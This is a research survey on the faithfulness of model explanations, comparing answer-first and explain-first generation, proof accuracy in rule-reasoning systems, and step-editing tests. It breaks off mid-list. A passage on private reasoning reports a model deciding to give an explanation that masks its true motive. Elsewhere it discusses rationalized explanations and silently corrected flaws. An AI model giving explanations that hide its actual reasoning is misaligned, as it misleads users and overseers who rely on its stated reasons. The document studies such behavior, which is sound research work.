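An explanation that comes after the answer may still draw on the same information as the answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tested this on e-SNLI and CoS-E, using T5 models that wrote a label and then an explanation.

One test added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. If the labels had broken down while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the model would probably have been producing them by separate processes. They broke down at about the same noise level. On one version of CoS-E, both were stable up to a noise variance of about 15 and failed at 20. By then the model was writing text like "a hamburger is a hamburger", so the test may show only that enough noise ruins all of the model's output.

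Their other, more specific test used gradients, which estimate how sensitive an output is to each input word, to find the words that mattered most for the label. When they hid these words and retrained the model, its explanations got worse than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also hurt the labels more than hiding random words did. The labels and explanations therefore depended on some of the same words.

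Wiegreffe and colleagues call these properties necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The tests would give the same results if the question were a common cause of the answer and the explanation, or if the model chose the answer first and then selected facts to support it.

They also found that a model answered less accurately when it couldn't see the question. Given only human explanations, it answered 84.8% of questions correctly on one version of CoS-E. Adding the question raised this to 90.4%, and on another version the gain was 12 points. For example, the explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is hard to use without knowing that the question was what people are trying to do when they eat one. Designers therefore have a good reason to let the model see the question when it answers, even though it can then answer without using the explanation.

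### The two orders in prompted models

With larger models, researchers could change the order just by changing the examples in the prompt. Ye and Durrett (2022) tested four models this way in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. The problems in one of their datasets resemble very small entailment trees. In one example, the model reads several facts, including that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, and has to say who hangs out with a student.

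Ye and Durrett checked whether each explanation was factual (supported by the text the model had read) and whether it was consistent (implied the model's answer). The table gives the percentages for this dataset.

| Model | Consistent, explanation first | Consistent, answer first | Factual, explanation first | Factual, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47 | 81 | 77 | 64 |
| GPT-3 | 65 | 83 | 59 | 52 |
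| InstructGPT | 65 | 95 | 73 | 52 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85 | 96 | 92 | 83 |

When the models answered before explaining, their explanations were more consistent with their answers but less factual. We would expect this from rationalization, because a model that has already given a wrong answer can often support it only by inventing a fact. The pattern didn't hold for InstructGPT on a harder dataset built from Wikipedia questions, where its explanations were both less consistent and less factual when it answered first.

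When InstructGPT wrote an explanation before answering, its answer didn't follow from the explanation in 35% of cases. Writing the explanation first therefore did not ensure that the model used it.

An explanation that had no effect on the answer can still help someone check it. When InstructGPT answered first, 90% of cases had either a factual explanation and a correct answer or a nonfactual explanation and a wrong answer. When it explained first, the figure was 67%. A false leaf in a post-hoc tree may therefore be a useful warning that the answer is wrong, even though it did not cause the error.

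On arithmetic problems, models were clearly more accurate when they reasoned before answering rather than after. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples to imitate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, examples with the reasoning before the answer more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. In a separate comparison on two large models, examples with the reasoning after the answer gave about the same accuracy as examples with no reasoning. This suggests that the examples did more than remind the model of relevant knowledge, since a reminder alone should have helped in either position.

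Wei and colleagues also had the models write a row of dots before answering, to give them extra computation without written steps, but this didn't help either. The content of the steps apparently mattered, at least for problems the models couldn't solve directly. On the easiest problems, which need only one step, writing out the reasoning made little difference or reduced accuracy. An explain-first tree is therefore more likely to affect the answer on questions the model can't answer without it.

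### Comparing the orders in recent models

Newer studies show that asking for an explanation can change a model's answer before the model writes any of the explanation. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. Accuracy improved in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with asking for the answer directly. The instruction must have caused the improvement, because the justification came after the answer. A user could stop the model after the answer and still benefit.

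The average relative improvement was 15.6%, but this includes some small absolute gains, such as a rise from 1.44% to 2.88% on a maths competition, which counts as a 100% improvement. Still, the result supports Herrewijnen and colleagues' concern that asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision. For a system that answers first, a more complete first factor would be p(a | x, i), where i is the instruction to explain. A reviewer comparing answers with and without trees should keep i the same, or the comparison will mix the effect of the tree with the effect of asking for it.

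Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, compared explaining first with answering first in two models that answer questions about images. On easy questions, one of the models, Qwen-VL, was about equally accurate in both orders and gave the same answer 91.5% of the time. But its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for recognizing that a sentence contradicted an image was 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. Some of the differences may come from formatting, because Qwen-VL often failed to give its answer in the required form when it explained first.

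If a model needs to write out a tree to reach its answer, making it answer first should change some answers. We would expect the answers to agree in both orders if the model can answer without the tree. Liang and colleagues argue that changing the order should have little effect on the answer if the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, but this reverses what we should expect if the explanation produced the answer.

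Agreement can also come from a shared bias. In one task, the other model, LLaVA, had to choose which of two images matched a caption, and it nearly always chose the first. When the second was correct, it was right only 0.8% of the time whether it explained before or after answering, and its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models cited largely the same evidence whether they wrote it before or after their explanation, with an average overlap of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt may be a common cause here too, since it influences everything that follows it.

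### When the visible order is not the real order

The models discussed so far write text in the order it appears on the page. Diffusion language models start with a masked output and fill it in over many steps, in almost any order. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the answer before the reasoning on several maths tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 67% in relative terms for a left-to-right model, but by at most 14% for the diffusion model LLaDA.

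LLaDA fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. On simple sums, it completed the answer after about 10 of 256 steps. On the hardest problems, it took about 203 steps, so much of the reasoning was in place before the answer. The answer still appeared above the reasoning, so a reviewer who saw only the finished text would get the order backwards. Nearly all of the answers to the hardest problems were wrong.

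A more common complication is private reasoning. Many current models write a long reasoning trace before their visible response, and the system may hide the trace from the user. Let r be this trace. A response that shows the tree before the answer then has three factors:

p(r | x) × p(t | r, x) × p(a | t, r, x)

If the private reasoning r already ends with "so Charlie is quiet", the model can write the tree to support that conclusion and then copy the answer from r. This looks like explain-then-predict to the user. The model may also work through the whole tree privately, give the answer, and then write out the same tree. The visible tree came too late to affect the answer, but the same argument may have produced that answer.

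Developers have a practical reason to put private or free-form reasoning before a structured tree. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that some models do much worse on maths when they have to write in a fixed format before they have finished reasoning, and that their performance recovered when they could reason freely first. A system that reasons first may produce better trees, but the tree is then a second account of reasoning that has already taken place.

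A model's visible solution can leave out much of its private reasoning. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classified the steps in both and found that steps evaluating earlier work made up 18.8% of the private traces but 5.4% of the visible solutions. Much of this omission is harmless, since readers rarely want every false start. But an entailment tree without the doubts and abandoned attempts also doesn't show how close the model came to another answer.

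Sometimes a model deliberately gives an explanation that differs from its private reasoning. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a model decided in its private trace to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. When the user asked why, the model wrote privately that it needed an answer that "sounds objective while masking my true motive". The system prompt had stated that users couldn't see the trace, so the example shows only that this can happen.

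Access to the private trace helps show whether the answer or the explanation came first, but it isn't conclusive, because a model may have chosen its answer before it began the trace. Cox and colleagues found this for chain of thought, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a similar pattern in its title.

### What a reviewer can conclude from the order

Before drawing any conclusion, the reviewer needs to know how the system generates text, whether there is private reasoning, and whether it chooses between several outputs.

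| How the system works | Could the visible tree have affected the answer? | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, answer first, one output | No | Whether the tree accurately describes how the model reached the answer |
| Answer first, but the system compares trees for several answers | Yes, through the choice | Whether the content of the trees decided it |
| Left to right, tree first | Yes | Whether the model used the tree |
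| Private reasoning, then tree, then answer | Yes | Whether the private reasoning had already settled the answer |
| Private reasoning, then answer, then tree | No | Whether the same argument appeared in the private reasoning |
| Diffusion model | Unknown from the finished text | When the model filled in each part |

An entailment tree written after the model has chosen its answer can still accurately describe how the model decided. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call this kind of accuracy explanatory faithfulness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*.

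To test whether explanations mention what influenced the answer, Siegel and colleagues insert a word into the input and see whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the word. In one case, a model read about a man sweeping the ground and someone entering a building, and judged whether the man was outdoors. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" moved the model from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% in "entailment". The new explanation mentioned only the sweeping. A reviewer could not have learned anything about the effect of "greyish" from knowing whether the model explained before or after answering.

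## Comparing answers with proofs in rule-reasoning models

The order of generation shows whether a proof could have affected an answer, but not whether it did. For the RuleTaker puzzles, researchers have the correct answer and the valid proofs for every question, so they can also count how often a model gets both right. If the model works out its answers from its proofs, correct proofs should nearly always come with correct answers, and wrong proofs should often come with wrong answers.

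### Answer, proof and full accuracy

Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PROVER*, built the first system to give proofs for RuleTaker puzzles and defined scores for it. **Answer accuracy** (QA, for question answering) is the percentage of questions with a right answer. **Proof accuracy** (PA) is the percentage with a right proof, and **full accuracy** (FA) is the percentage with both. Every question belongs in one cell of this table:

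| | Right proof | Wrong proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | FA | QA − FA |
| **Wrong answer** | PA − FA | 100 − QA − PA + FA |

QA counts all right answers and PA counts all right proofs, so subtracting FA from QA leaves the right answers with wrong proofs, and subtracting it from PA leaves the right proofs with wrong answers. Both differences count mismatches between answer and proof. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gives 70 right proofs, and gets both right on 65. Then 25 questions have a right answer and a wrong proof, 5 have a right proof and a wrong answer, and 5 have neither right.

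A right answer with a wrong proof is fairly weak evidence that the model didn't use the proof. With only two possible answers, a model that used a flawed proof could still be right by chance, and the error may not affect the conclusion. A perfect proof that Charlie is quiet, followed by the answer "false", is harder to explain. Either the answer didn't depend on the proof, or the model failed to draw the right answer from it.

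If answers and proofs were unrelated, FA would be about QA × PA, which is 63% in the example. Because no cell can be negative, FA must be between QA + PA − 100 and the smaller of QA and PA.

### PRover's separate classifiers

PRover is built on RoBERTa, a language model that turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects the words around it. RoBERTa reads the facts, rules and question, and three classifiers use the resulting vectors:

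- The answer classifier takes one vector that summarizes the whole input and chooses true or false.
- The node classifier averages the vectors for each sentence and decides whether that fact or rule belongs in the proof.
- The edge classifier looks at pairs of sentences and decides whether one feeds into the other.

An optimization routine then finds the best-scoring set of edges that connects the chosen sentences. In the Charlie example, the node classifier should choose the five leaves. The edge classifier should link "Charlie is blue" to the rule that blue people are kind, and that rule to "Kind people are young". PRover's proofs leave out intermediate conclusions such as "Charlie is kind".

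Training minimizes the sum of the three classifiers' errors, so all three shape the same encoder. But the answer classifier never receives the chosen nodes or edges, so a PRover proof cannot have produced the answer it accompanies. The answer classifier has the same design as the original RuleTaker model, which wrote no proofs. The question is a common cause of the answer and the proof, and PRover's scores are an example of the results a model with this structure can produce.

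On questions that need five steps, PRover's answers were right 99.3% of the time and its proofs 65.1%. Both were right on 65.1% of the questions, so 34.2% had a right answer and a wrong proof. When the proof was wrong, the answer was still right about 98% of the time (34.2 out of 34.9). Across all depths, PRover, which has proof classifiers, answered 99.3% of questions correctly, compared with 99.2% for the RuleTaker model, which doesn't have them.

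Learning to give proofs helped PRover answer questions deeper than those in its training data. After training only on questions whose answers could be looked up without inference, it answered 68.7% of the full test set correctly, compared with 53.5% for RuleTaker. Presumably, the proofs in the training data improved the shared encoder. This is an effect of training on proofs in general, and it doesn't mean that the proof of any particular answer helped produce that answer.

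### Why matching scores show little

Saha and colleagues defend PRover's consistency by pointing out that its full accuracy matches its proof accuracy, which means that when the proof is right, the answer is almost always right too.

With answers this accurate, the match was nearly guaranteed. At depth five, FA had to fall between 64.4% (99.3 + 65.1 − 100) and 65.1%. If the correctness of the answers had been unrelated to that of the proofs, FA would have been about 64.6%, only half a point below the actual figure.

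PRover's wrong answers still tended to come with wrong proofs, which is some evidence of a relationship. PRover answered about 140 of the 20,192 test questions incorrectly. If those errors had been unrelated to the proofs, about 120 of them would have come with a right proof, but the published percentages imply that at most 20 did. This could happen because some questions are hard for both the answer classifier and the proof classifiers, even if neither depends on the other.

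The match between PRover's answers and proofs disappeared when it had less training data. In *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained it on 1,000 questions instead of about 70,000. Answer accuracy fell to 51.3%, proof accuracy to 28.0% and full accuracy (both correct) to 15.0%. Nearly half of the correct proofs therefore came with a wrong answer (13.0% of all questions). If the correctness of answers and proofs had been unrelated, full accuracy would have been about the same, at 14.4%. Sun and colleagues note that PRover's question-answering and proof modules can make independent errors, especially when training data is scarce.

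They also tested this version on hand-written puzzles about birds and electric circuits, which it had not seen in training. It produced correct proofs for 59.5% of the questions, but half of those proofs came with a wrong answer, so the answers with correct proofs were right no more often than chance.

Some of PRover's "wrong" proofs may be acceptable, because Saha and colleagues count a proof as right only if the whole graph exactly matches any one of the reference proofs. A proof with a single extra fact is counted as wrong. At depth five, PRover found six of the seven edges on average. In about 35% of the cases where the edges were wrong, PRover had included all the reference edges and added others. If all those additions were harmless, proof accuracy would rise from 65% to about 77%, and the share of right answers with wrong proofs would fall from 34% to about 22%. The strict scoring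 could therefore account for about a third of the mismatch.

### Conditioning the answer on the proof

Saha and colleagues suggested that a later system could predict the answer from the proof. Sun and colleagues built one, called PRobr. It predicts the nodes and edges first, then gives each possible answer a score that depends on them:

score(a) = Φ(a) × ∏ᵢ Φᵢ(vᵢ, a) × ∏ᵢⱼ Φᵢⱼ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ, a)

Here a is the answer (true or false), vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the proof and 0 if not, and eᵢⱼ is 1 if the proof has an edge from sentence i to sentence j. Each Φ is a positive number from a small neural network. PRobr chooses the answer with the higher score, so what matters is the ratio of the two scores. In logarithms, this is a sum:

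log [score(true) / score(false)] = direct term + node terms + edge terms

The direct term comes from Φ(a), which uses a vector summarizing the whole input, as PRover's answer classifier does. If the direct term is +5 and the node and edge terms add up to −2, PRobr answers "true" even though the terms tied to the proof favour "false". The node and edge terms also depend on more than the proof. Their sentence vectors can carry information from anywhere in the input, and even a sentence left out of the proof contributes a term.

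The table compares the two systems. "Unseen domains" are the puzzles about birds and circuits, and a context is a set of facts and rules that several questions share.

| System, training data and test | QA | PA | FA | Right answer, wrong proof | Right proof, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover, full data, depth 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 34.2 | 0.0 |
| PRobr, full data, depth 5 | 100 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
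| PRover, 1,000 questions, all depths | 51.3 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 13.0 |
| PRobr, 1,000 questions, all depths | 82.1 | 21.1 | 18.4 | 63.7 | 2.7 |
| PRover, 1,000 questions, unseen domains | 50.4 | 59.5 | 29.9 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| PRobr, 1,000 questions, unseen domains | 51.3 | 34.6 | 17.3 | 34.0 | 17.3 |
| PRobr, 10% of contexts, unseen domains | 99.9 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| PRobr, full data, unseen domains | 96.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

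When trained on 1,000 questions, PRobr gave a right proof with a wrong answer 2.7% of the time, compared with 13.0% for PRover. Sun and colleagues see this smaller gap between proof accuracy and full accuracy (answer and proof both right) as a benefit of their approach, but most of the reduction follows from PRobr's better answers. PRobr got 82.1% of answers and 21.1% of proofs right, so this mismatch would have occurred only 3.8% of the time even if its answers and proofs were unrelated. On unseen domains, where PRobr's answers were barely better than guesses, half of its right proofs came with wrong answers, which is the rate expected if the two were unrelated.

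When trained on 10% of the contexts, PRobr answered 99.9% of the questions from unseen domains correctly, but only 55.4% of its proofs were right. When Sun and colleagues trained it on all the contexts, its proof accuracy rose by 24 points while its answer accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that what PRobr learns about proofs in one domain helps it answer questions in another, even if the proofs don't transfer well. The answers may instead have come mostly through the bypass.

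Another experiment by Sun and colleagues fits the bypass explanation. PRobr normally learns to answer using its own predicted proofs, including the wrong ones. They also trained a version that learned to answer using the reference proofs. With 10% of the contexts, this version's proofs were slightly better on unseen domains (59.6%), but its answers were much worse (80.9%). A model that learns to answer only from correct proofs may come to rely on the proof, and then answer wrongly when its own proof is faulty. The standard PRobr had to learn to answer correctly despite faulty proofs, which it could do by giving them less weight. It might instead have learned to get the right answer from proofs with its typical mistakes. The accuracy scores can't distinguish these explanations, but editing the proof and recomputing the answer could.

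### ProofWriter's All-At-Once mode

PRover and PRobr select and connect sentences that are already in the input. ProofWriter generates its proofs as text, including the intermediate conclusions, in one of two very different modes. In the one-pass mode, which Tafjord and colleagues call All-At-Once, a fine-tuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters gives the answer and then the proof.

The model also writes the proof backwards. For Charlie, it starts with the last rule (big and young people are quiet) and works down to the fact that Charlie is blue. The text of the intermediate conclusions, such as "Charlie is kind", comes last, after the model has given both the answer and the structure of the proof.

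Tafjord and colleagues trained this mode on questions that needed up to three steps, then tested it on deeper ones. The table shows its results under the closed-world assumption alongside those of the Iterative mode, which derives one conclusion at a time. "Right and confirmed" refers to a check on each step that only All-At-Once proofs need.

| Steps needed | All-At-Once answers (%) | All-At-Once proofs (%) | Right and confirmed (%) | Iterative answers (%) | Iterative proofs (%) |
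|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

At five steps, All-At-Once gave a right answer with a wrong proof on at least 72.9 − 27.4 = 45.5% of the questions. Luck could account for some of these. If the model knew the answer to a fraction k of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 72.9% gives k = 45.8%, with another 27.1% right by luck. That leaves at least 18% of the questions with a wrong proof and a right answer that luck can't explain. For PRover at depth five, the same calculation gives only 0.7% right by luck.

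The gap between answers and proofs was wider in a smaller version of the model, with 770 million parameters. At five steps, it gave more right answers (92.3%) but fewer right proofs (12.4%) than the large model. Under the open-world assumption, where "unknown" is a third option and guessing is harder, it got 98.9% of answers and 24.4% of proofs right. These models could evidently reach correct answers that they couldn't prove.

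Knowing the right answer seems to help a model surprisingly little in finding a right proof. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on free-form reasoning by four recent language models, comparing prompts that included the correct answer with prompts that did not. When the models had to find errors in someone else's reasoning, 11 of 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. The quality of the models' own reasoning improved on one of four datasets but not consistently on the others. A post-hoc proof can therefore be poor even when the answer is correct.

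### Asking the model to confirm each step

Tafjord and colleagues recognized that a model in All-At-Once mode might generate steps it would not otherwise label true, so they tested each step as a separate question. In the Charlie example, they would give the model only "Charlie is kind" and "Kind people are young", and ask whether Charlie is young. A proof passes if the model answers yes to every question.

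The model confirmed nearly all the correct proofs that were no deeper than those in training. At five steps, it confirmed only about half, so 13.8% of the five-step questions had a proof that was both correct and confirmed. Tafjord and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to wrong intermediate conclusions, because the model is almost perfect on one-step questions. The earlier proof score could miss these errors when it ignored the wording of intermediate conclusions, as it did in the comparison of ProofWriter with PRover. The check is also only partial in the closed world, because the model needs all the facts and rules to verify that something can't be proved.

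Newer models also write steps that they reject when asked about them separately. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write machine-checkable formal proofs and compared the proofs with the models' judgments about entailment. Even top models were often inconsistent, including some that scored well on individual tasks.

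A step that a model rejects probably doesn't represent how it would reason, but a model can also accept a step that it didn't use to reach its answer. A person who guessed the answer to a puzzle would likewise agree with every line of the published solution. The confirmed 13.8% could therefore still be rationalizations.

### ProofWriter's Iterative mode

In the Iterative mode, the model derives conclusions without being given the question or an answer, so it cannot construct the proof to fit an answer. Each round prompts the model only for a conclusion that follows from the facts in one step. Once the model generates no more conclusions, a program looks for the question or its negation.

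This mode was much better at questions deeper than those in training. On questions requiring five steps, 98.9% of its answers and 87.8% of its proofs were correct. Each round requires only one step of inference, so a deeper question mostly adds more rounds of a task already learned in training.

Its answers and proofs still differ by 11.1 points, but for a different reason. The program reads the answer from the list of conclusions, so a wrong proof beside a right answer records flawed steps that happened to reach the right conclusion. The record is less certain within a single step, because the model writes each conclusion before naming the fact and rule behind it. It might correctly infer that Charlie is young but cite the wrong rule. A system can therefore have many mismatches between answers and proofs even though its answers depend on its earlier conclusions.

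The gap between answer and proof accuracy can also be small when the proofs don't influence the answers. In a separate test on the puzzles about birds and circuits, All-At-Once answered 85.5% of the questions correctly and proved 84.5%, a gap of one point. It still wrote every answer before its proof, so the proofs had no more influence on the answers than they did at five steps. The questions it couldn't prove were mostly ones it couldn't answer either. Pairing a perfect answer key with a separate, perfect theorem prover would bring all three scores to 100%, even though the answers would not depend on the proofs at all.

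### How a model can answer without a proof

A model that gives right answers with wrong proofs may carry out the inference internally and then describe it badly. It may also have learned a shortcut, a pattern in the training data that lets it predict the answer without following the rules.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found that logic puzzles contain many shortcuts. Their puzzles resemble RuleTaker's but are simpler, with no negation. Each gives some facts about Alice, such as "Alice is happy", and some rules, and asks whether another adjective applies to her. Adding a rule can make more statements provable and never makes a provable one unprovable, so statements in puzzles with many rules are more likely to be true. In one of the paper's datasets, the answer was "true" for about 50% of puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80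 rules.

Shortcuts can also combine. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers were "true". This rose to 97.5% when the average number of adjectives per fact or rule was also between 2.65 and 2.75, and to 99.1% when there were also exactly 58 rules. In those cases, a model could answer almost perfectly by counting facts, adjectives and rules.

To find out whether a model was using such patterns, Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles in two ways. In the rule-first method, they chose the facts and rules at random and worked out which statements were true. In the answer-first method, they decided which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce any puzzle in the collection, but the resulting sets of puzzles have different statistics. A model that has learned to reason should do equally well on both sets.

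After training on rule-first puzzles, BERT answered 95.5% of new rule-first puzzles correctly at six steps, but only 57.3% of answer-first ones. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem, because accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed how they generated answer-first puzzles. The architecture was capable of the task, since the researchers could set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. Removing the link between the number of rules and the answer from the rule-first training data raised accuracy on six-step answer-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is good evidence that the original model had been using the number of rules.

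These models gave only answers, so a natural remedy would be to make a model write out a proof first. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, tried this on the same puzzles. They trained WP-BART to write a whole proof ending in "true" or "false", and SIP-BART to choose one rule at a time while a conventional program applies the rule and updates the list of facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all depths.

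| Training → test puzzles | BERT, answer only | WP-BART, whole proof first | SIP-BART, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first → answer-first | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Answer-first → rule-first | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| Rule-first → rule-first | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| Rule-first → answer-first | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |

Writing the proof first did not stop WP-BART from learning shortcuts. False statements become more common as puzzles get deeper, and the version trained on answer-first puzzles seems to have learned to answer "false" to deep questions. On rule-first puzzles that needed six steps, it labeled only about 3% of true statements as true. Its accuracy there was still 76.5%, because about 76% of the statements were false.

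Enström and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair to whole proofs. Splitting the proofs into steps gave SIP-BART many more training examples, and WP-BART may have had trouble learning what a failed proof should look like. They also didn't report how many of WP-BART's proofs were right, so we can't calculate how often its answers and proofs disagreed.

Every step of SIP-BART's proofs was checked. In every test, at least 99.1% of the proofs were free of errors, although the model's answers were slightly more accurate than its proofs. Some of the errors came from BART's earlier training on ordinary English. In one puzzle, the model had to determine whether "cute" was true, and it stopped with the answer "true" after proving "adorable". The program applied the rules, but the model controlled when the proof ended, so it could reach an answer that the proof didn't support.

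### Scoring proofs without a reference

Current language models usually explain their answers in free-form text, which almost never matches a reference proof word for word. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, instead check the reasoning with a theorem prover. A language model translates the premises, reasoning steps and conclusion into formal logic. The prover then checks whether each step follows from the premises, and whether the correct steps together are enough to settle the question. This method can credit a valid argument that is missing from the reference proofs.

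Zheng and colleagues can then divide right answers more finely than FA does. The proof behind a right answer may be complete with no wrong steps, complete with some errors, free of errors but incomplete, or both incomplete and wrong in places. In one ProofWriter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both gave the right answer, but only GPT-4o's reasoning was valid. GPT-3.5 Turbo made two unsupported claims and contradicted a premise, and its remaining steps didn't prove the conclusion. Across ten models and 10,830 responses, models trained specifically for reasoning, especially DeepSeek-R1, wrote more coherent arguments than general models with similar answer accuracy.

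Exact matching can be too strict, but this method can have the opposite problem. The prover checks each step against all the original premises, not just the steps that came before it. As Zheng and colleagues describe the procedure, a response that stated only "Charlie is quiet" would count as a complete proof, because that one step is true and settles the question.

*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for individual steps. Each must follow from the premises it cites, use only one rule of inference, and reach a conclusion that some later step uses. Under these rules, a model couldn't jump from "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is quiet", or pad the proof with true but irrelevant remarks. The last requirement concerns only the links between written steps, so a model that had already guessed "true" could still write a proof that meets it.

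## Editing or deleting steps to see whether the answer changes

A model can produce a correct answer and a correct entailment tree separately, so accuracy on both doesn't show whether it used the tree to reach the answer. A more direct test is to edit or delete steps in the tree and ask the model to answer again. If the answer depends on the tree, it should change when the tree's argument changes.

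### The procedure

The test is for models that write the tree before the answer. It has seven steps:

1. Have the model write a tree and an answer.
2. Choose a step in the tree.
3. Delete the step, corrupt it or replace it, without changing the question or the source (the facts and rules that the model reads).
4. Either keep the steps that came after it or have the model write them again.
5. Ask for the answer again, with the edited tree in view.
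6. Compare the new answer with the one that the edited tree implies.
7. Repeat the test with a control edit, which should leave the answer the same.

Suppose a model has written the full Charlie tree and answered that "Charlie is quiet" is true, in a closed world where the tree's five leaves are the only source facts. "Charlie is young" is a good conclusion to edit because the root depends on it directly. If the researcher deletes it, the model can infer it again from the rest of the tree, and it isn't clear what the answer should be. If the researcher instead changes it to "Charlie is not young", the answer should be "false".

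After that edit, the tree contradicts itself, because the branch below still contains the premises that Charlie is kind and that kind people are young. It is better to also change the rule in the tree to "Kind people are not young", so that the tree is a consistent argument that conflicts only with the source. The researcher should also remove the root, or the model could copy "Charlie is quiet" from it.

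When a researcher edits a lower step, such as "Charlie is kind", the result depends on the choice in step 4 between keeping the later steps and having the model rewrite them. If the researcher keeps them, the tree still contains "Charlie is young", and a model that reads only the last few lines will keep its answer. If the model rewrites them, it may undo the edit. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning into models' reasoning traces, counts a model as faithful if it openly corrects the flaw or follows it to a wrong answer, and as unfaithful if it corrects the flaw silently.

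The model should also treat the edited text as its own, so Somov and colleagues put the edited structure at the start of the model's response and have the model continue from there. If the model reasons privately first, editing only the visible tree leaves the original argument in the private trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* therefore inserts text at the beginning of the private trace and keeps the question the same.

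An edit can make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. *LIFT* (2025) captures this with a score based on the probability of the original answer:

s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here a is the original answer, q is the question, r is the original reasoning, and r′ is the reasoning after the researcher replaces one step and the model rewrites the later ones. If the edit lowers the probability of "true" from 0.9 to 0.6, then s = log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.4. The model would still answer "true", but the edit had some effect.

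### Editing the tree, the source or both

The researcher could make the same change, from "Kind people are young" to "Kind people are not young", in the source instead of the tree, or in both. In the table, changing "the tree" also includes changing "Charlie is young" to "Charlie is not young".

| What the researcher edits | Answer if the model uses the tree | Answer if the model uses the source directly |
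|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | True |
| The tree | False | True |
| The source | True | False |
| Both | False | False |
| Only the wording of the tree (control) | True | True |

Editing both the source and the tree tests whether the model can solve the changed puzzle. It cannot show whether the model used the tree, because reasoning from either one leads to "false". If the model still answers "true" when both include the statement that kind people aren't young, it has trouble with the logic, and we can learn little from its answer after an edit to the tree alone.

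This check matters because even recent models often fail to carry a change through a problem. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gave models chains of arithmetic operations, then repeated each problem with one intermediate value changed. They edited the problem, not the model's reasoning. Four models gave the right new answer 44% to 56% of the time. Another model solved all 20 of its original problems but only 12 of the changed ones.

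Pan and Pan also found that the result depends on which questions the researcher counts. One model, GLM-5.3, gave the right new answer on 50.7% of all problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved. The difference follows from a simple identity:

gap = Cov(first answer right, new answer right) / P(first answer right)

The covariance is positive if a model that solves a problem is also more likely to solve the changed version. In that case, leaving out the questions a model first got wrong makes it look more responsive to edits. All four models had a positive gap, but it was statistically significant for only two.

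For the control edit, the researcher could change "Charlie is young" to "It is true that Charlie is young". A synonym such as "youthful" would be riskier because no rule in the puzzle contains that word. If 40% of answers change after the real edit and 15% after the control, the change in meaning accounts for only about 25 of the 40 percentage points.

Paraphrasing can change the reasoning as well as the wording. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase the first three quarters of a piece of reasoning, then let the original model finish it. The paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as replacing one word with its opposite. Because the paraphrases had altered the reasoning substantially, Resck and colleagues classed paraphrasing as a form of corruption. Researchers should read a sample of their control edits before relying on them.

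### The original tests on free-form reasoning

Many later editing experiments use tests from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They worked with a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote short chains of thought, four sentences long on average, before answering multiple-choice questions. They changed the reasoning in four ways:

- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning off after a given sentence and asks for the answer.
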